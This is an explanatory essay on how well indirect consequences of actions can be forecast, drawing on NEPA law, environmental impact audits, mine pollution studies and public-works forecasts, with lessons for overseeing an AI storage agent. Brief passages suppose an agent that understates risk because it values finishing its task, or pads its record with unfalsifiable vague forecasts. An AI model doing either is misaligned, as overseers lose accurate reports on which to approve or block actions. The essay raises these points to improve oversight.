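# How well indirect consequences can be forecast, and what that means for overseeing AI agents

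## What counts as an indirect consequence, and what forecasting one involves

An indirect consequence of an action is an effect that happens through at least one intermediate step, often another person's or system's response. Regulators and engineers have long had to forecast such effects before approving a project, and companies now ask AI agents to forecast them before the agents act.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its storage costs. The agent deletes several folders that nobody has opened for eleven months, and the monthly bill falls. Five weeks later, another team runs its yearly report, which fails because it needs last year's figures from one of the deleted folders.

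The freed disk space is a direct consequence because the deletion produces it without any intermediate step. The failed report is indirect because it also required a second team to run a program that relied on the folder. The lower bill is strictly indirect too, since it depends on the storage provider's billing system, but that system is so regular that it makes the bill little harder to forecast. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar distinction in the nineteenth century. According to Econlib, an online library of economics, he held that a bad economist considers only the visible effect of a policy, while a good one also considers the effects that people have to foresee.

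An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task over many steps. The tools are ordinary programs that the system can call, such as one that lists files or one that deletes them. After each call, the system reads the result and chooses its next action. A chatbot that recommends deleting a folder leaves the deletion to a person, but an agent deletes the folder itself, so a forecast is useful only if it comes before the agent calls the tool.

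To make the forecast, the agent needs a world model, which predicts how an environment will change after an action. This can be a separate component or the general knowledge about file systems and offices that a language model picked up in training. Given a command to delete a folder, a world model might predict that the folder will disappear and 40 gigabytes will come free. That prediction is correct, but it doesn't help forecast the effect on the yearly report, which depends on facts the storage system does not hold, such as another team's calendar. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches, measured in steps or time.

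### Unintended and unanticipated effects

Most people would correctly call the failed report an unintended consequence, but that phrase covers two different situations. An effect is unintended if the actor did not aim for it, whether or not they foresaw it. It is unanticipated if the actor did not foresee it, whether or not it was welcome. Together, these distinctions give four combinations. The storage case can illustrate all four, though one only loosely.

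| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The storage bill falls. | Strictly nothing, since nobody can aim at an effect without having it in mind. The nearest case: the bill falls further than planned because other teams hear of the clean-up and delete old files of their own. |
| Unintended | Searches of old projects run slower, because the agent also moved some files to cheaper disks. It expected this and accepted it. | The yearly report fails. |

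The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote the founding analysis of the subject, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", in 1936, and traced such consequences to causes including ignorance and error. But in his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and most of social science followed. The social scientist Frank de Zwart, who has traced this history, counted about 110,000 Google Scholar results for "unintended consequences" and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences".

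De Zwart objects that the merger hides effects that people foresaw and went ahead with anyway. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, does not want its side effects but knows about them and judges that the benefits outweigh them. By 2010, official Chinese statistics showed 118 boys born for every 100 girls. De Zwart cites the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who found that officials had anticipated this problem and had stifled research on it. Yet scholars commonly describe the imbalance as an unintended consequence of the one-child policy, which gives the impression that it surprised the government. Daniel Ellsberg similarly argued that successive presidents had heard detailed warnings about the outcome of the Vietnam War before they made the decisions that led to it.

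De Zwart concedes that each case needs its own evidence of what the decision-makers knew, and for governments that evidence may stay in closed archives for decades. An agent's overseer can get it more easily if the agent had to write down its forecast before acting and somebody kept it. The overseer needs to know what the agent foresaw because the remedies differ. If the agent foresaw the slower searches, the issue is whether it had the authority to accept them on other people's behalf. If it did not foresee the failed report, the forecast was at fault, and tighter rules about acceptable side effects would not have helped.

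### Four tasks inside one forecast

Forecasting a consequence involves listing the possible effects, judging how likely each one is and how large it would be, and attributing it to the action.

The forecaster first lists the possible effects. For the deletion, the list might include a broken program, the loss of the only copy of a contract, and a breach of a rule on how long the company must keep its records. Errors in this step are the hardest to repair, because the forecaster doesn't estimate the probability or size of an effect that isn't on the list, and so in practice treats it as impossible.

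An indirect effect usually needs several things to go wrong in sequence, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some program still reads the folder. If one does, there is a 50% chance that no other copy of the data exists, and if none does, a 60% chance that nobody notices before the program next runs. The probability of a failed report is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%. Each figure has to be conditional on the steps before it, because multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the wrong answer when the steps are related. An error in one figure also changes the result by the same proportion. If the true chance that a program reads the folder is 20%, the result doubles to 6%.

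The size of a consequence matters as much as its probability. Suppose deleting the folder saves $1,200 a year but has a 3% chance of making a report fail. If a failed report would cost the company $50,000 in missed deadlines, the expected loss is $1,500, and the agent should leave the folder alone. If fixing the report would only take an afternoon of someone's time, worth perhaps $400, the expected loss is $12, and the deletion is an easy choice.

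Attribution means comparing what happens when the agent acts with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had it not acted. The difference is the effect of the action. If the reporting team had rewritten its program in the autumn and introduced a bug that would have crashed it anyway, the deletion did not cause the failure, even if it appears to have. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so attribution remains a judgment even after the event. Attribution can also raise a question of responsibility that measurement cannot answer. If the reporting team broke a company rule by keeping its only copy in a folder marked temporary, the deletion still caused the failure, but people may disagree about whether to hold it against the agent.

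A forecaster can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. A language model might list forty possible harms, including the one that later occurs, but rate all forty as "possible". An engineer with good records might know that about one deletion in fifty breaks something, but not which deletion will do so next or how much damage it will cause. To know what to fix, someone therefore has to learn which task the forecaster did badly, not only that the forecaster was wrong.

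### The vocabulary of accuracy

Four terms describe how good such forecasts are. To illustrate all four, suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, 20 of which would break something.

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable class of cases, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. It is the natural starting point for a forecast about the next deletion. Choosing the comparable class takes judgment, because deletions in December, when teams run their yearly reports, may go wrong far more often than deletions in June.

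Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the agent gives each of 100 deletions a 10% chance of causing trouble and about ten of them do, it is well calibrated at 10%. If 2% of all 1,000 deletions cause trouble, a forecaster that gave every deletion a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would be useless for deciding which ones a person should check.

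Recall and precision measure how well an agent identifies harmful actions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deletions are harmful, and the agent flags 50 deletions, including 15 of the harmful ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the agent flagged, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were harmful, which is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The agent misses five harmful deletions, and a reviewer spends time on 35 harmless ones. Flagging everything would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 2%. Recall is harder to establish in practice because somebody first has to find all the harmful cases, including failures that nobody has yet traced back to a deletion.

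### How far to look: the Seven County case

Every effect has effects of its own, so a forecaster needs a stopping point. Where to put it has been in dispute in US environmental law for half a century. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they take major actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the proposed action's "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects (Congressional Research Service, *Deference Squared*, 2025). For decades, until the Trump administration rescinded them in 2025, federal regulations explicitly included indirect effects. The 1978 definition, quoted in Paterson's *After Cumulative Effects* (2026), covered effects that an action causes later or farther away, as long as they were still reasonably foreseeable. It measured indirectness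 by time and distance and didn't mention how many other people's decisions came in between.

The dispute that reached the Supreme Court concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah, meant to carry waxy crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new rail lines, produced an impact statement that ran to more than 3,600 pages with its supporting documents. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, arranges the possible effects by distance. The closest were the effects of building and running the line, which everyone agreed counted. The others were, in order, the extra drilling that the line would serve, heavier traffic on other railways (with its accidents and spills), and pollution from refineries on the Gulf Coast, hundreds of miles away.

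The Board approved the railway without studying the drilling and refining in detail. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and in August 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with them on this point. The court reasoned that the railway was undisputedly meant to increase oil production, that the resulting harms were foreseeable, and that the Board could have refused permission because of them. But other appeals courts had disagreed. According to *Seven County Coalition v. Eagle County Colorado*, the Supreme Court's notice of the question to be argued, five appeals courts let an agency end its review at the limits of its own authority, and two required it to study any reasonably foreseeable impact.

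The Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0 on May 29, 2025. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion for five justices, and Justice Sotomayor wrote a separate opinion for the other three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Gorsuch took no part.

The majority accepted that the drilling and refining might be foreseeable. Its main reason for not attributing them to the Board's decision was that they were separate projects, which other people would decide on and the Board did not regulate. In the passage Paterson quotes, a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". Proximate causation is a term from the law of injuries for a cause close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it. An agency could therefore draw a "manageable line" around the project it was reviewing.

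The majority's second reason, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was that judges should let the agency decide where to draw that line if its choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The majority also worried that endless review had made railways, housing and power lines scarcer and more expensive. It pointed to 2023 amendments in which Congress set limits of 150 pages and two years for an impact statement.

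Justice Sotomayor reached the same result with a shorter argument. Railways have to carry whatever lawful freight customers bring them, so the Board could not have used the oil as a reason to reject the line, and it did not need to study effects it could not act on.

The ruling left room for reviewing some indirect effects. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* points to a passage where the Court says a project's own effects may count even if they occur outside the project's area or appear later. Schaeffer's *NEPA, Reconsidered*, a fairly sympathetic summary, describes the outcome as a trade-off between complete analysis and limits that agencies can administer.

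Critics think the Court gave up too much. Lazarus points out that the Board had already estimated how many extra oil wells the line would bring, which makes it hard to argue that such effects could not be forecast. Lazarus also argues that forecasts change decisions even when the law does not require an agency to act on them, because officials who discover a harm often reduce it, and without a duty to look they may never discover it. The evidence on both the costs and the benefits of looking is thin. Lazarus says the majority cited no authority for its claims about lost infrastructure, but Lazarus's own case for the benefits relies on official guidance, past lawsuits and a 1997 government study that reported what participants believed.

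Paterson objects that the Court now lets agencies ask whether they regulate the activity that produces an effect, when they used to ask whether the effect was a foreseeable result of their own action. The change matters a great deal for oil and gas infrastructure, because the largest effects tend to come from extraction and burning, which the agency approving a pipeline or railway seldom controls. Paterson's example is the Keystone XL pipeline. A 2014 review estimated that crude from Canadian tar sands produces about 17% more greenhouse gas per barrel over its life cycle than average US crude. Under the new rule, the State Department could have left that comparison out.

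The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief on the losing side, also argues from the text, noting that in 2023 Congress wrote the duty to study reasonably foreseeable effects into the statute and rejected proposals to exclude indirect ones. Lazarus finds the opinion unclear on the basic question of whether the law itself excludes effects like the drilling or merely allows an agency to leave them out.

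Lower courts have mostly deferred to agencies since then. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* reports the same of the appeals courts. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of decisions and found that agencies had won more than 80% of them, though the law firm advises project sponsors. Agencies could still lose if they ignored an obviously adjacent project or did not analyze combined effects at all.

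A company could give its agent a rule much like the Court's, under which the agent forecasts effects only on what it has authority to manage and leaves the rest to others. Such a rule takes little effort to follow and is easy to check. In the Utah case, much of what the rule left out fell to other regulators, who oversee wells and refineries separately. The storage agent's company has nobody in that role. The yearly report belongs to another team, so the agent would not consider the deletion's effect on it, and that team would not know a deletion was under way. Before adopting the rule, the company would have to assign someone to watch for the effects it leaves out.

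## How accurate environmental impact forecasts have been

Environmental impact statements offer one of the longest records for judging forecasts of an action's effects. The United States has required them since 1970. More than 190 countries have some form of law on assessing impacts, according to *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)* (Retief, Bond and colleagues, 2026).

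Assessors, the specialists who write a statement, usually consult the people affected, choose the area and period to study, and list the project's possible effects. They then propose mitigation, meaning measures to avoid, reduce or compensate for harm, and judge whether any remaining harm is significant. Officials weigh that judgment against the project's benefits when deciding whether to approve it.

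A post-audit compares those forecasts with what happened after the project was built. Suppose assessors forecast that a quarry would raise noise at the nearest house by 3 decibels. An auditor needs noise readings from before and after the quarry opened, and has to rule out other causes, such as a new road. If nobody took the earlier reading, or if the assessors wrote only that noise "may increase", the auditor has little to compare.

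### What share of forecasts came true

In a study published in 1987, auditors in the United States compared 239 forecasts from a cross-section of 29 environmental impact statements with the actual results. They rated few forecasts as plainly wrong and found even fewer effects that the assessors had not anticipated. But only 30% of the effects, about 72, were clearly close to the forecast. Almost as many forecasts passed mainly because they were vaguely worded.

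The largest British audit also had mixed results. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions for 28 projects. They could check only 488 of the predictions, and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate.

The 383 successes are 79% of the predictions that the auditors could check, but only 44% of all the predictions. The true share of correct predictions in the full set could be anywhere from 44%, if all 377 unchecked predictions were wrong, to 88%, if all were right. It would be about 79% only if the unchecked predictions were right about as often as the checked ones, which is doubtful because the main reasons for not checking a prediction were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing.

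An Australian audit by R.C. Buckley, published in 1991, examined testable predictions that gave a number and found that their average accuracy was 44%. This figure is an average of how close the predicted numbers came to the measured ones. The British 44% is the share of predictions that passed, most of which probably contained no number, so the match is a coincidence and neither figure supports the other.

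Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments* (2000), a magazine article that describes Buckley's work at second hand, compares the result unfavorably with flipping a coin. The comparison is mistaken, because a coin flip cannot estimate a quantity such as how much salt will seep from a pond, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two may still be useful to an engineer. The article also reports that the predictions were occasionally wrong by a factor of more than 100. This is much more worrying, because a single error of that size could matter more than all the others together, and an average hides it.

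Buckley also found that predictions that underestimated an impact were 33% accurate on average, compared with 53% for the other predictions. Part of that gap is to be expected, because the second group includes any predictions that were exactly right. Still, someone relying on these statements would have been misled most, on average, where the harm was greater than predicted.

### How vague forecasts pass

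A vague forecast is easy to get right because many outcomes are consistent with it. If assessors write that a bypass "may have some effect on local shops", they will be right whether trade falls by 2% or by 40%, and arguably even if it rises. A forecast that trade will fall by 5% to 10% would be wrong under most outcomes. An auditor who only counts successes would score the first forecast higher, even though a shopkeeper would learn almost nothing from it.

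*Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) reported early results from eight British projects, for which assessors had made 366 predictions. Of these, 78% were qualitative, meaning they described an effect in words without giving an amount. Auditors could check 57% of the predictions, and nearly three-quarters of those were accurate. For a qualitative prediction, "accurate" may mean little more than that the effect occurred in the expected direction.

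Forecasts are sometimes vague for good reason. Assessors may know that a road will draw traffic away from a village but have no sound basis for a figure, and inventing one would be worse than describing the effect honestly in words. They could still give a range and say how sure they are of it. Assessors tend not to do this, according to *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an article from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand. The article suggests that some are unaware of the uncertainty, while others want to appear confident and avoid challenge.

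Mitigation plans can be just as vague. In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) reviewed 68 recent statements from seven jurisdictions, including Brazil, California, Queensland, and England and Wales. They estimated that typically between 5% and 11% of mitigation measures were qualified by phrases such as "where feasible" or "to the extent possible". Readers could not tell whether the developer would carry out these measures, so forecasts that relied on them were also indefinite.

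An AI agent could build up an excellent record in the same way, by writing before every deletion that "some downstream processes may be affected". Nobody could show that this forecast was wrong, but it would not help an overseer decide which deletions to stop. A success rate is therefore only informative when reported with how many of the forecasts were specific enough to fail and how many somebody checked.

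### Water pollution at US metal mines

The most detailed evidence on why forecasts fail comes from mining. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) covers US mines that produce metals such as gold, silver and copper. Broken rock at these mines can contain sulfide minerals, which react with air and water to form acid. The acid dissolves toxic metals and can carry them into streams and groundwater. Mines can also leak cyanide, which many use to extract gold.

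The study's funding and sample are both reasons for some caution. Earthworks, a non-profit that works to protect communities from the harms of mining, made the publication possible, with support from the Wilburforce Foundation. The team sent drafts to federal and state regulators and to industry consultants, but could not get every example reviewed.

The team identified 183 major mines that had operated since 1975 or were under development, 137 of which were subject to the National Environmental Policy Act. After about 16 months of requests to agencies and library searches, the researchers had documents for 71 mines and chose 25 of those for close study. They wanted a range of locations, metals and climates, but they also needed mines with accessible water quality data, so California and Montana were over-represented and copper mines under-represented. Groundwater lay within 50 feet of the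 surface, or emerged in springs, at 72% of the chosen mines, compared with 59% of the 71. The chosen mines were therefore at somewhat greater risk of polluting groundwater than the 71 overall.

The impact statements contained two kinds of forecast. Forecasts of what the researchers call "potential" water quality described how the mine might affect the water if nobody took protective measures. Forecasts of "predicted" water quality assumed that planned mitigation was in place. Typical measures included putting liners under waste ponds and mixing acid-producing rock with rock that neutralizes acid.

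Mining polluted surface water beyond legal standards at 15 of the 25 mines. Groundwater failed to meet drinking-water standards at 16, but at three of these, all in Nevada, conditions that existed before mining may have been the cause, which leaves 13 clear cases. The table shows how many of the mines that broke standards had been forecast to have a low impact.

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
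| Mines where mining broke the standards | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of these, forecast to have low impact without mitigation | 4 of 15 | 2 of 13 |
| Of these, forecast to have low impact with mitigation | 11 of 15 | 10 of 13 |

Counting on mitigation made the forecasts less accurate. Of the mines that later broke the standards, assessors had missed the danger to surface water at about a quarter when they left mitigation out of their forecasts, and at about three-quarters when they included it.

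These counts cover only the mines that went wrong, so they don't show how often the more pessimistic forecasts were false alarms. *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, a 2006 conference paper by the same team (Maest, Kuipers and colleagues), gives enough detail to check this for 13 mines. All 13 had a stream on site or discharged into surface water, and had rock with a moderate or high potential to produce acid or release contaminants. Eleven exceeded surface water standards or permit limits.

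Some of these mines had several impact statements, so the figures here use the most pessimistic rating for each mine. Assuming no mitigation, assessors forecast a moderate or high impact at ten mines. Nine of the 11 mines that broke the standards were among them, which gives a recall of 82% and a precision of 90%. Assuming mitigation, assessors forecast a moderate or high impact at only three mines. All three broke the standards, so precision was 100%, but recall was only 27%. At two of the three, assessors had forecast a low impact in the original statement and raised the rating only in a later one.

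The high precision of the forecasts without mitigation is limited evidence of skill, because 11 of these 13 mines broke the standards and almost any warning would have been right. These forecasts also often missed acid drainage. It developed at nine of the 25 mines, and at eight of those nine the assessors had at first forecast a low potential for it or given no information. Assessors sometimes took rock samples that did not represent what the miners would dig up, or assumed that a new mine would behave like an old one nearby.

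But the most common problem was that protective measures failed. Kuipers and colleagues found this at 16 of the 25 mines, compared with 11 where assessors had misjudged the chemistry of the rock and six where they had misjudged the movement of water. (Some mines had more than one problem.) At nine mines, a liner leaked, an embankment failed or waste spilled. At Grouse Creek in Idaho, for example, a waste pond leaked into groundwater, and cyanide then reached surface water. At Beal Mountain in Montana, a protective measure created a new route for pollution. The operator disposed of water by spreading it on land, and groundwater there later exceeded the standards for nitrate, iron and cyanide.

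A forecast that includes mitigation assumes that people will design the protection for the right conditions, build it properly and maintain it for decades. Assessors rarely examine that assumption. In the statements in their sample that rated effects both before and after mitigation, Singh and colleagues found 447 significant effects for which the assessors proposed a remedy. The assessors concluded that 425 of these (95%) would no longer be significant after mitigation. The researchers found that none of the 68 statements assessed both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. They did not check what happened later, so the 95% shows how confident the assessors were, not how often they were wrong. Assessors at the US mines were similarly confident, and often wrong.

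A base rate from similar mines might have improved the forecasts. Eleven of the 13 mines with risky rock and nearby surface water broke the surface water standards, compared with four of the other 12. Someone who knew only those two facts about a site could have given a better warning than the assessors' final forecasts did. The comparison favors the base rate, because it is tested on the same mines it was calculated from, and nobody had compiled it when the assessors were writing. But the assessors already had most of the facts about each site and lacked only a record of how similar mines had turned out.

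An agent that proposes to delete a folder might likewise rate the risk as low because a backup exists. Its overseer should ask for two forecasts, one that assumes the backup works and one that assumes it does not. If the forecast risk is low only when the backup works, somebody should test the backup before the agent deletes anything.

### When approval depends on the forecast

Nearly all the mine assessors forecast that water would meet the standards once mitigation was in place. Maest and colleagues explain that the regulator could not have approved a mine without that forecast, with some exceptions, such as for water inside the pit in states that do not regulate it. Because the forecast was almost always the same, it could not help anyone tell a safe mine from a dangerous one.

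This arrangement could distort the record in two ways. The more obvious is pressure on the people making the forecast. A developer who needs a particular answer has reason to hire assessors who tend to give it, and assessors have reason to resolve doubtful points in the developer's favor. Without lying, an assessor can choose the more optimistic of two reasonable assumptions about a mine's liner, then about rainfall and rock chemistry, until a mine that would probably break the standards appears to meet them.

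The other distortion would occur even if every assessor were impartial. Suppose developers propose 100 mines, half of which would break the standards, and assessors judge 80% of each half correctly. They forecast clean water for 40 of the 50 clean mines and, by mistake, for 10 of the 50 polluting ones. The regulator approves those 50 mines and rejects the rest. An auditor later finds that 10 of the approved mines broke the standards despite forecasts of clean water. The assessors look too optimistic, but they also wrongly forecast pollution at 10 clean mines, and the auditor can't detect those errors because the mines were never built.

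So the fact that most of the polluting mines had favorable forecasts proves little on its own. The overall failure rate is more revealing. In the example, 20% of approved mines broke the standards, whereas Kuipers and colleagues found that 60% of the mines in their sample broke them in surface water alone. Unbiased assessors who were right 80% of the time would produce that result only if about 86% of all proposed mines were polluters, in which case regulators would have to reject about 71% of proposals.

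Rejection on that scale seems unlikely. Among the projects that Singh and colleagues reviewed, regulators had approved 78% and rejected 4%, with the rest undecided. But those projects were more recent than the mines and mostly outside the United States, and developers may drop or redesign a bad proposal before anyone counts it. Even so, selection probably explains only part of the optimism in the mines' forecasts.

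Forecasts of benefits can also reveal bias. Assessors who were inaccurate but unbiased would underestimate benefits about as often as they overestimated them. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia and found that the mines produced only 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast corporate tax revenue. Officials often approve such projects on the grounds that the economic benefits outweigh the environmental damage.

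The errors in both sets of mines favored approval, since the forecasts understated harm in one set and overstated benefits in the other. Pressure from the approval process would produce this pattern. But three mines in one industry are a small sample, and a fall in coal prices could cause the same shortfall in benefits without any bias in the original forecast. Honest overconfidence among engineers would also produce much the same errors as pressure from a client, and these audits cannot distinguish the two, which call for different remedies. Better records of how often liners leak might reduce overconfidence, while addressing pressure would require someone other than the developer to choose and pay the assessors.

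The same problem arises if a company lets an agent delete any folder when the agent forecasts less than a 1% chance of harm. The agent may have learned to value finishing its task, which would give it a reason to understate the risk. Even if it has no such tendency, some deletions will be approved because the agent underestimated their risk, and others will be blocked because it overestimated it. Every harmful deletion that goes ahead will have had a forecast below 1%, and the overseer will never see which of the blocked deletions would have been harmless. Approved deletions will therefore tend to cause harm more often than the agent forecast, unless its forecasts already allow for this effect.

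### Indirect and cumulative effects

Very little of this evidence isolates indirect effects. The general audits in the United States, Britain and Australia mixed many kinds of forecast, and their headline figures do not separate effects by the number of steps between cause and effect. Collard and colleagues describe the jobs and tax revenue they audited as direct benefits. Pollution from a leaking pond does pass through intermediate steps, but these are mostly physical, such as seepage through soil. Forecasting them doesn't require predicting how customers, competitors or other agencies will respond, which is often the hardest part of an indirect forecast.

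The audit that comes closest to testing forecasts of indirect effects covers Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in southwest England. Glasson describes choosing indicators for each of the developer's forecasts and obligations, tracking them during construction, and then rating the forecasts red, amber or green. The sectors include transport, accommodation and community life as well as the natural environment. Effects on accommodation are indirect because they depend on where thousands of workers choose to live and how landlords respond. Accuracy varied by sector, but this is only one project, and the audit covered only the early years of construction. Glasson lists a lack of good monitoring data among the problems.

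Cumulative effects, which build up from several projects or pressures together, are even harder to audit because assessors seldom make forecasts that can be checked. The combined damage from two projects may be more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Singh and colleagues found that only 4% of statements explicitly considered either possibility, and another 15% considered simple addition. Only three of the 68 statements used a model that traced how a cause would lead to an effect on a particular part of the environment. In a survey of 324 practitioners in the mid-1990s, 53% said that the state of the science severely limited their ability to identify cumulative effects.

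Assessors also tend to forecast over too short a period. Acid drainage can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Singh and colleagues examined nine mining projects at risk of it and found that most assessors had forecast no more than four years past closure. Only one had used a period that matched the scientific evidence. If acid appeared twenty years after closure, an auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes might find no error, because no forecast covered that year.

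Most audits can also easily overlook effects that nobody forecast, because the auditor usually starts with the list of forecasts and looks for the outcome of each. Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across 28 projects, and EIANZ also says that assessors rarely miss an effect entirely. These findings suggest that assessors miss few of the effects an auditor would notice on a site visit, but they are weaker evidence about effects that occur years later or many miles away.

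Auditors can reduce this problem by identifying a project's actual effects before they read the forecasts. Consultants tried this in the early 1990s at a surface coal mine in eastern Oklahoma, which regulators had approved after a short assessment and a finding of no significant impact. Using observation, simple measurements and local experts, they found vibration from blasting and dust from coal transport beyond the site, neither of which the assessors had forecast. One mine with a brief assessment is weak evidence of how often full impact statements miss such effects, but it shows that the order in which auditors work can change how many unanticipated effects they find.

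Missing data is a larger problem and could bias the results in either direction. Monitoring is expensive, and few clients pay consultants to come back and do it. In Canadian Consulting Engineer, the consultant Ann Joyner says that firms use formulas to decide how far a waste site should be from houses but seldom go back to ask whether the residents were disturbed. According to the same article, monitoring is more likely to be adequate where a permit or regulation requires it. Auditors therefore know most about the effects that regulators considered important enough to measure.

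If regulators monitor most closely where they expect trouble, or start measuring after people complain, the data will over-represent failures and make forecasters look worse than they are. This may have happened in the mine study, which relied partly on later impact statements describing problems that had already appeared. But some mines that had not broken any standards when the study ended in 2006 may have done so since, because pollution can take years to reach a monitoring well.

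Gaps in monitoring probably make forecasts of indirect effects look better than they were. An effect several steps removed from a project may occur outside the area anyone monitors, and the people it harms may not know that the project caused it. Nobody writes a monitoring plan for an effect they didn't anticipate, so an auditor finds neither a forecast nor a measurement and doesn't count the missed effect as a failure.

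## How forecasts fared for public works, regulation and social policy

Environmental assessors may have an unusually hard job. The effects they forecast can take decades to appear, often underground, and the developers who pay them want a particular answer. People who forecast the cost of a railway, the response of firms to a new regulation or the result of a psychology experiment don't face all of these difficulties. If those forecasts are also poor, the poor record of environmental forecasts is probably not a special case.

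### Public works

Before a government builds a railway or a dam, planners forecast what construction will cost and how much people will use the result. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared such forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. The projects date from 1927 to 2013 and fall into eight types, including roads, bridges, power plants and dams. The forecasts were those officials had when they decided to build, and the outcomes were construction costs or benefits in the first year of operation. Flyvbjerg and Bester had both cost and benefit data for only 327 projects.

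On average, construction cost more than forecast for every type of project, by 24% for roads and 85% for dams after adjusting for inflation. Rail lines cost 40% more than forecast and carried 34% fewer passengers. Both errors lower the ratio of benefits to costs. If planners expected a rail line to bring benefits of $200 million at a cost of $100 million, the forecast ratio would be 2. With average errors, the benefits would be $132 million and the cost $140 million, a ratio of about 0.94, so the line would cost more than it was worth.

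The forecast ratio in this example is 112% too high. Flyvbjerg and Bester estimate that planners typically overestimate the ratio by about 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. Roads seem to fall below that range, since their benefits were close to forecast on average and their costs were only 24% over forecast.

Planners forecast traffic better than construction cost, even though traffic is a more indirect effect that depends on where thousands of people choose to travel. First-year benefits averaged 94% of the forecast across all projects with data. They were fairly close to the forecast for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants, but fell 58% short for bus rapid transit, a type with only a handful of projects. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and the samples for benefits are small. Even so, the number of steps between an action and its effect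 does not seem to determine how hard the effect is to forecast. Familiarity may matter more, since a new road often serves people who already drive, whereas a new rail line depends on people changing how they travel.

Flyvbjerg and Bester found that the forecasts did not improve over 86 years. As with the approved mines, selection may explain part of the optimism. But project owners are less likely to release data on projects that went badly, so the researchers expect the true overruns to be larger than the ones they measured.

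Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that such misleading forecasts probably lead governments to start projects that do more harm than good. In *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, Välilä (2024) accepts that the errors are large and systematic, but replies that the data show how far projects fell short of expectations, not whether they were worth building. If planners forecast a benefit-cost ratio of 4 and the true ratio is 2, the forecast was 100% too high, but the project still returned $2 in benefits for every dollar spent. The data also leave out running costs, pollution and benefits to people other than users.

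To test whether projects could be worthwhile despite errors of this size, Välilä ran 1,000 simulations using the average errors in the database. Benefits exceeded costs in 87.5% of them, and in 51% when Välilä used the errors for bus rapid transit, the project type with the worst errors. The simulations assumed that planners expected first-year benefits worth between 10% and 50% of the construction cost. Välilä concedes that large, long-lived projects may fall below 10%, so the results do not establish that most real projects are worthwhile. But they support the view that a badly biased forecast can still lead to the right decision if the margin is wide enough. For example, an agent that underestimates a risk by half will still choose correctly if the saving is ten times the loss it forecast.

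### Regulation

Regulators, by contrast, have tended to overestimate costs. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared agencies' forecasts with later studies of 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution or workplace safety. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

Total cost is the cost of each unit of clean-up multiplied by the number of units, and the two federal agencies in the study were much better at forecasting the cost per unit. When they were wrong about it, they overestimated about as often as they underestimated. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install a $200,000 filter, for a total of $20 million, but only 60 do. The actual total is $12 million, so the forecast was 67% too high even though the agency knew exactly what a filter costs.

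Whether that is good news depends on why the other 40 factories did not install one. If they were already clean, the agency misjudged what would have happened without the rule. They may instead have ignored the rule, which would leave the air dirtier than the agency promised. The researchers' working paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), gives examples of both. Forecasts for the 1990 limits on sulfur dioxide from power plants left out about two million tons of reductions that railway deregulation and other unrelated changes would have brought anyway. Industry spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule protecting workers at coke ovens, mainly because many firms did not fully comply.

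Innovation was the other main cause. Analysts expected scrubbers to remove 80% to 85% of the sulfur from a power plant's exhaust, but scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Engineers also found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulfur coal, though analysts had assumed a limit of 5%. Economic incentives such as tradable permits reward firms for finding cheaper methods, and agencies overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used them.

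People can also respond in simpler ways. When US regulators set a limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected at least 17,000 animals to be destroyed. Farmers took steps to reduce the limit's effect on their herds, and only three cows had to be destroyed. The forecast would have been reasonable if the farmers had done nothing.

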